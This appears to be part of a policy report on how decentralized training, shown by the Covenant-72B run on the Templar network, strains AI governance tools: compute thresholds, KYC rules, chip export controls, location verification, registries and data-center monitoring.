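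Compute structuring means dividing a training run so that no single provider or report shows its full size. Templar's run was spread out in this way, but Covenant AI publicized the project and a public blockchain recorded the peers. The concern is that a developer who wanted to avoid oversight could use the same training methods.

The main proposed answer is for cloud providers to share information. Each provider's records cover only its own customers, but combined records might show that several customers are working on the same run. That connection would have been easy to find with Templar, because every peer exchanged its updates through storage at Cloudflare.

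Doing this routinely would be harder. Providers would have to share confidential customer details with competitors or a government body. They would also need to examine rentals as small as eight chips, which are too common to be suspicious. And the system would miss peers that own their hardware or rent it in countries that don't take part.

### Are thresholds still useful?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argued in autumn 2024 that compute thresholds would not last. His essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses "decentralized training" to mean any training across several data centers, even if one company owns them all.

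Part of Ball's case applies wherever training happens. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies over time. If regulators raise the threshold to exempt those companies, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball points out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests.

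Spreading the training across sites adds to the problem by making the total compute harder for a government to see. Ball was especially critical of KYC rules with a compute cutoff, because people can see from the cutoff how much they can rent at one facility without a check.

Ball did not know whether developers could train a model across data centers with different owners, or on different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has shown that training across different owners is possible. It provides less evidence about mixing chips, because Templar's peers normally used the same type.

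*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds as a way for regulators to decide which models to examine. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, so passing a threshold should only trigger a closer look, including tests of what the model can do. A developer can usually estimate compute before training begins, while tests of a model's abilities come later, cost more, and give results that vary with the method. The article accepts that developers may try to get around a threshold, and suggests also watching compute use below it and adding other criteria such as test scores. The EU already has a version of this, in which the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

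On this view, a first filter should let Covenant-72B through, as the stricter rules do, because the model performs like one from 2023.

Templar's method does weaken two of the article's other arguments. The first is that regulators could check a developer's figures against cloud bills. This is practical when a few large providers do most of the business, but in a decentralized run the bills go to many customers at many companies, and some peers have no bill. The second is that heavy compute use shows a developer can afford to comply. In a decentralized run, the contributors pay for the compute, while the duties could fall on a small team.

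Ball's objection is strongest against rules that measure compute at each facility or for each customer, as KYC cutoffs do. It is weaker against the EU's threshold, which applies to a model's total training compute, wherever it was trained. When a named organizer publishes the model, the Commission knows whom to ask for that total, even if the organizer can only estimate it.

Progress in algorithms may be a bigger problem for thresholds than decentralization. The institute's article cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If so, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP can now train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP a little over three years ago. Covenant-72B fell well short of that, since it only roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which used less than twice as much compute. A better model trained with the same compute as Covenant-72B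 could come much closer and still be below the EU's threshold by a factor of 21, whether its developer trained it over the internet or in one building.

The EU is under pressure to change its threshold for a different reason. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the focus on frontier models. It would also leave decentralized runs below the threshold until mid-2029, if their compute keeps growing 5x a year.

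A separate, lower threshold for open models would avoid that delay. The institute's article calls this reasonable for some requirements, because anyone can train an open model further and its developer cannot take it back. But the AI Act currently places fewer duties on open models than on closed ones below 10²⁵ FLOP.

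## Do chip export controls and data-center monitoring still work?

Export controls and data-center monitoring act on hardware, so neither relies on a developer to report its training compute. Export controls still limit decentralized training by restricting the supply of chips. Monitoring of large data centers would have missed Covenant-72B's training run even if it had taken place in a single building.

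### Why chip supply still matters

Templar's method reduces the data that machines exchange, but the machines still do all the arithmetic. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. A decentralized run may need more chips than a data-center run to produce an equally good model, because copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Large cloud companies can also adopt any useful technique that decentralized projects invent, and they have far more chips to use it on.

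The chips also need a lot of memory. Training normally takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and the optimizer's running averages. For 72.7 billion parameters, that comes to about 1,160 gigabytes. Eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes in total, while eight H100s have 640. Splitting the model among machines, as Pluralis Research did, reduces the memory each machine needs but not the total amount of computation. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and on the equipment that links chips inside a server.

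Limits on communication speed between servers look less useful. Ansari describes a proposal, which grew out of a Commerce Department request for comment, to restrict chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second of communication outside an authorized group. In Templar's reported results, peers downloaded at up to 500 megabits per second, one-sixteenth of that limit. If each peer's eight chips had formed an authorized group, the restriction would not have slowed the run.

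### What export controls miss in an open network

Export controls depend on knowing who ends up with the chips, but Templar does not check who owns the chips its participants use. It rewards participants "purely based on analysis of their compressed pseudo-gradients", according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. An operator in Shenzhen with smuggled chips could earn tokens on the same terms as an operator in Texas.

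A Chinese developer with smuggled chips, however, would gain more by training its own model than by contributing to one that everybody receives. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That much power could run about 100,000 of Templar's peers. If the estimate is roughly right, diverted chips are a far bigger problem for export controls than a network that averaged 17 useful contributors.

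Export controls also do not cover the finished model. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under an Apache license, which lets anyone use and share it. A company that cannot buy B200s can therefore download a model trained on 160 of them. The release barely weakened the controls, because Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which is about as capable, had been available since 2023. An open network would weaken them more if it trained a model better than those already free to download.

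The United States has dropped its only export classification specific to model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally removed the classification in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened the controls on chips. The classification exempted published weights, so it would never have applied to Covenant-72B.

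### US chip controls in late 2026

The November rule targets Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the export controls, said the rule would bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide that much have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception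 for qualifying US companies. BIS is taking comments until January 19, so the details may change.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000.

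A Templar peer with eight B200s has a TPP of 288,000, or 2.4% of the limit. Twenty such peers have a combined TPP of 5.76 million, less than half the limit. A Chinese company could therefore have rented every chip in the Covenant-72B run from one foreign data center without reaching the limit. If it rented the 333 B200s that the limit allows and ran them as efficiently as Templar's peers did, it could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, three times the compute of Covenant-72B.

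The rule accounts for training across several sites by adding together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should make it harder for one Chinese company to rent a large distributed cluster from an operator with many sites. An open network fits the definition poorly because its peers have different owners and no common customer. To apply the rule, a supplier would also have to know what the other peers were doing.

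### Withdrawing a model or stopping a run

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. The order could work because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and could cut off customers' access.

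The department could serve a similar order on Covenant AI and on the websites that host Covenant-72B. The company and the websites could stop offering downloads, but people who already had the model would keep it, including contributors who received a complete copy during training. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 145 gigabytes, which fits on a single B200. Kryś and colleagues note that serving an open model to many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters. A government could therefore restrict commercial use more easily than private use.

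An order during training would have had a greater effect. If Cloudflare had blocked the peers' storage accounts, or the leading validator had stopped selecting updates, the shared run would have stalled within about 20 minutes. Restarting it would have required new storage or a new validator, but the contributors already had everything else they needed to continue from the last shared version. Governments should not count on a network shutting down when its organizer leaves, since Subnet 3 had a new organizer within days of Covenant AI's departure.

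Kryś and colleagues worry about a network with no central points. Its machines would coordinate directly, check one another's work and replace any that dropped out. If the model proved dangerous during training, no company could stop the run. Templar was not yet this decentralized.

One way to stop a training run that has no operator would be to disable its chips. Ansari reviews proposals under which a chip would need a regularly renewed digital license and would stop or slow down without one, in one design to 1% of its normal speed. Whoever enforced the licenses could act without knowing who organized the run, but they would have to identify the chips involved or else disable many that were not.

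Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Older chips would remain in use. Other governments would also have good reason to refuse chips that the United States could switch off.

### What monitoring can detect

Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at up to 14.3 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes. Twenty of these servers draw about 286 kilowatts, not counting cooling, although some of Templar's contributors had more than eight chips. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimates the computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2 data center at 946 megawatts, about 3,300 times as much.

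Satellites and electricity records can reveal Colossus 2, but they would not reveal a Templar peer, or even all 20 peers if they were in one building. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Runs of this size have always been too small to detect by their power use.

Spreading hardware across many sites does more to hide larger runs. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take about 285 peers drawing about 4 megawatts, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 2,850 peers drawing about 41 megawatts. A 41-megawatt data center is hard to hide, but 2,850 servers in separate buildings would look like ordinary business equipment. Rahman finds that training on scattered hardware could exceed existing compute thresholds, though the cost climbs steeply as runs grow.

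In power records, AI training can also look like climate modeling or any other heavy computation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Cloud providers have better data. In tests that Ansari cites, software used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide, however, and accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. Even a correct result would show only that a server was training something, which is legal and common.

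### Few companies own enough chips

Two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argued in March 2025 that governments could monitor the owners of chips instead of individual buildings. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports their estimate that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-center computing power to train a frontier model, even across many locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The article adds that connecting scattered data centers would take a lot of new fiber-optic cable, which would also be easy to notice.

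This answer is convincing when one company owns all the sites. But Templar's contributors pooled hardware from many owners, none of whom needed enough chips to stand out as a major buyer. They also used existing internet connections, so there was no cable construction to notice.

Whether the argument still works depends on the size of the run. Epoch AI's estimates imply that everyone outside the five largest owners held about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At Templar's efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 52,000 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of that total. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Epoch AI considers possible for a one-gigawatt data center, would need about 1.6 million in the same time, roughly a third of the total. Training across so many peers would reduce efficiency and raise both figures.

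An open network could pass 10²⁶ FLOP without any of the largest chip owners if it could pay enough smaller owners to join, but it is very unlikely to attract a third of the smaller owners' chips. Monitoring a short list of companies remains a good way to find frontier training, though it could miss a pooled run that only just exceeded the legal thresholds.

The Transformer article also warns that companies may need fewer large sites and less new cable as they rely more on reinforcement learning, which would weaken the argument.

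### Tracking the chips themselves

Several proposals would give regulators information about individual chips or servers. Ansari rates how close the hardware measures are to use, but the rating doesn't cover whistleblower rewards.

| Measure | Readiness | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Usable now | Which chips are at a known site, and possibly what they are doing |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who owns enough chips to run a peer |
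| Software location checks | Near-term | Whether an exported chip has moved somewhere it should not be |
| On-chip compute meters | Needs research and development | How much computing a chip has done |
| Whistleblower rewards | Not rated | Smuggling, or a secret run that insiders know about |

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Ansari considers this practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could produce them at 14 nanometers or below. Registering chips that buyers already have would be much harder.

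The usefulness of data-center monitoring would depend on the smallest cluster of chips that regulators chose to track. One of the strictest proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory to be in a monitored facility.

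A standard Covenant-72B peer would exceed that limit:

8 × 2,250 ÷ 989 ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents

Its 1,440 gigabytes of memory would also exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit. The proposal treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the 20 peers would count as a single cluster of about 364 H100-equivalents. The clause would also cover smaller peers that could fall below the limit individually, but inspectors would first have to discover that the peers were working together.

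The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Covenant-72B, trained with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval, and its network of anonymous contributors could hardly have met the monitoring requirements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Location checks are closer to becoming law. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a maximum distance:

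distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometers away from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chip locations this way worldwide for under $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

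The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they had been diverted. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators were expected to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. It was still under consideration in mid-November.

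The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

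The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that site inspections are only one of the options and that the bill calls for "periodic" visits instead of surprise ones. The objection is sound, because an operator who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand.

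Location checks would help detect the smuggled server in Shenzhen, whether or not it had joined an open network. They would do nothing about a peer in a permitted country, because they show only a chip's location, not what it is computing.

Whistleblowers could supply some of the missing information. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The House still had to approve it. Rewards would have added little for Covenant-72B, because its organizers publicized it and it broke no known export rule. They could be more useful against a secret run with many participants, any of whom might report it. But anonymous contributors may know very little about one another, and the bill covers only export violations.

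Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff. Inspectors could visit the 20 sites of a run like Covenant-72B if they had the addresses. Visiting 2,850 sites would be impractical, so inspectors would have to choose a sample using registry records and tips. Rahman recommends combining these measures with forensic accounting to trace chip purchases.
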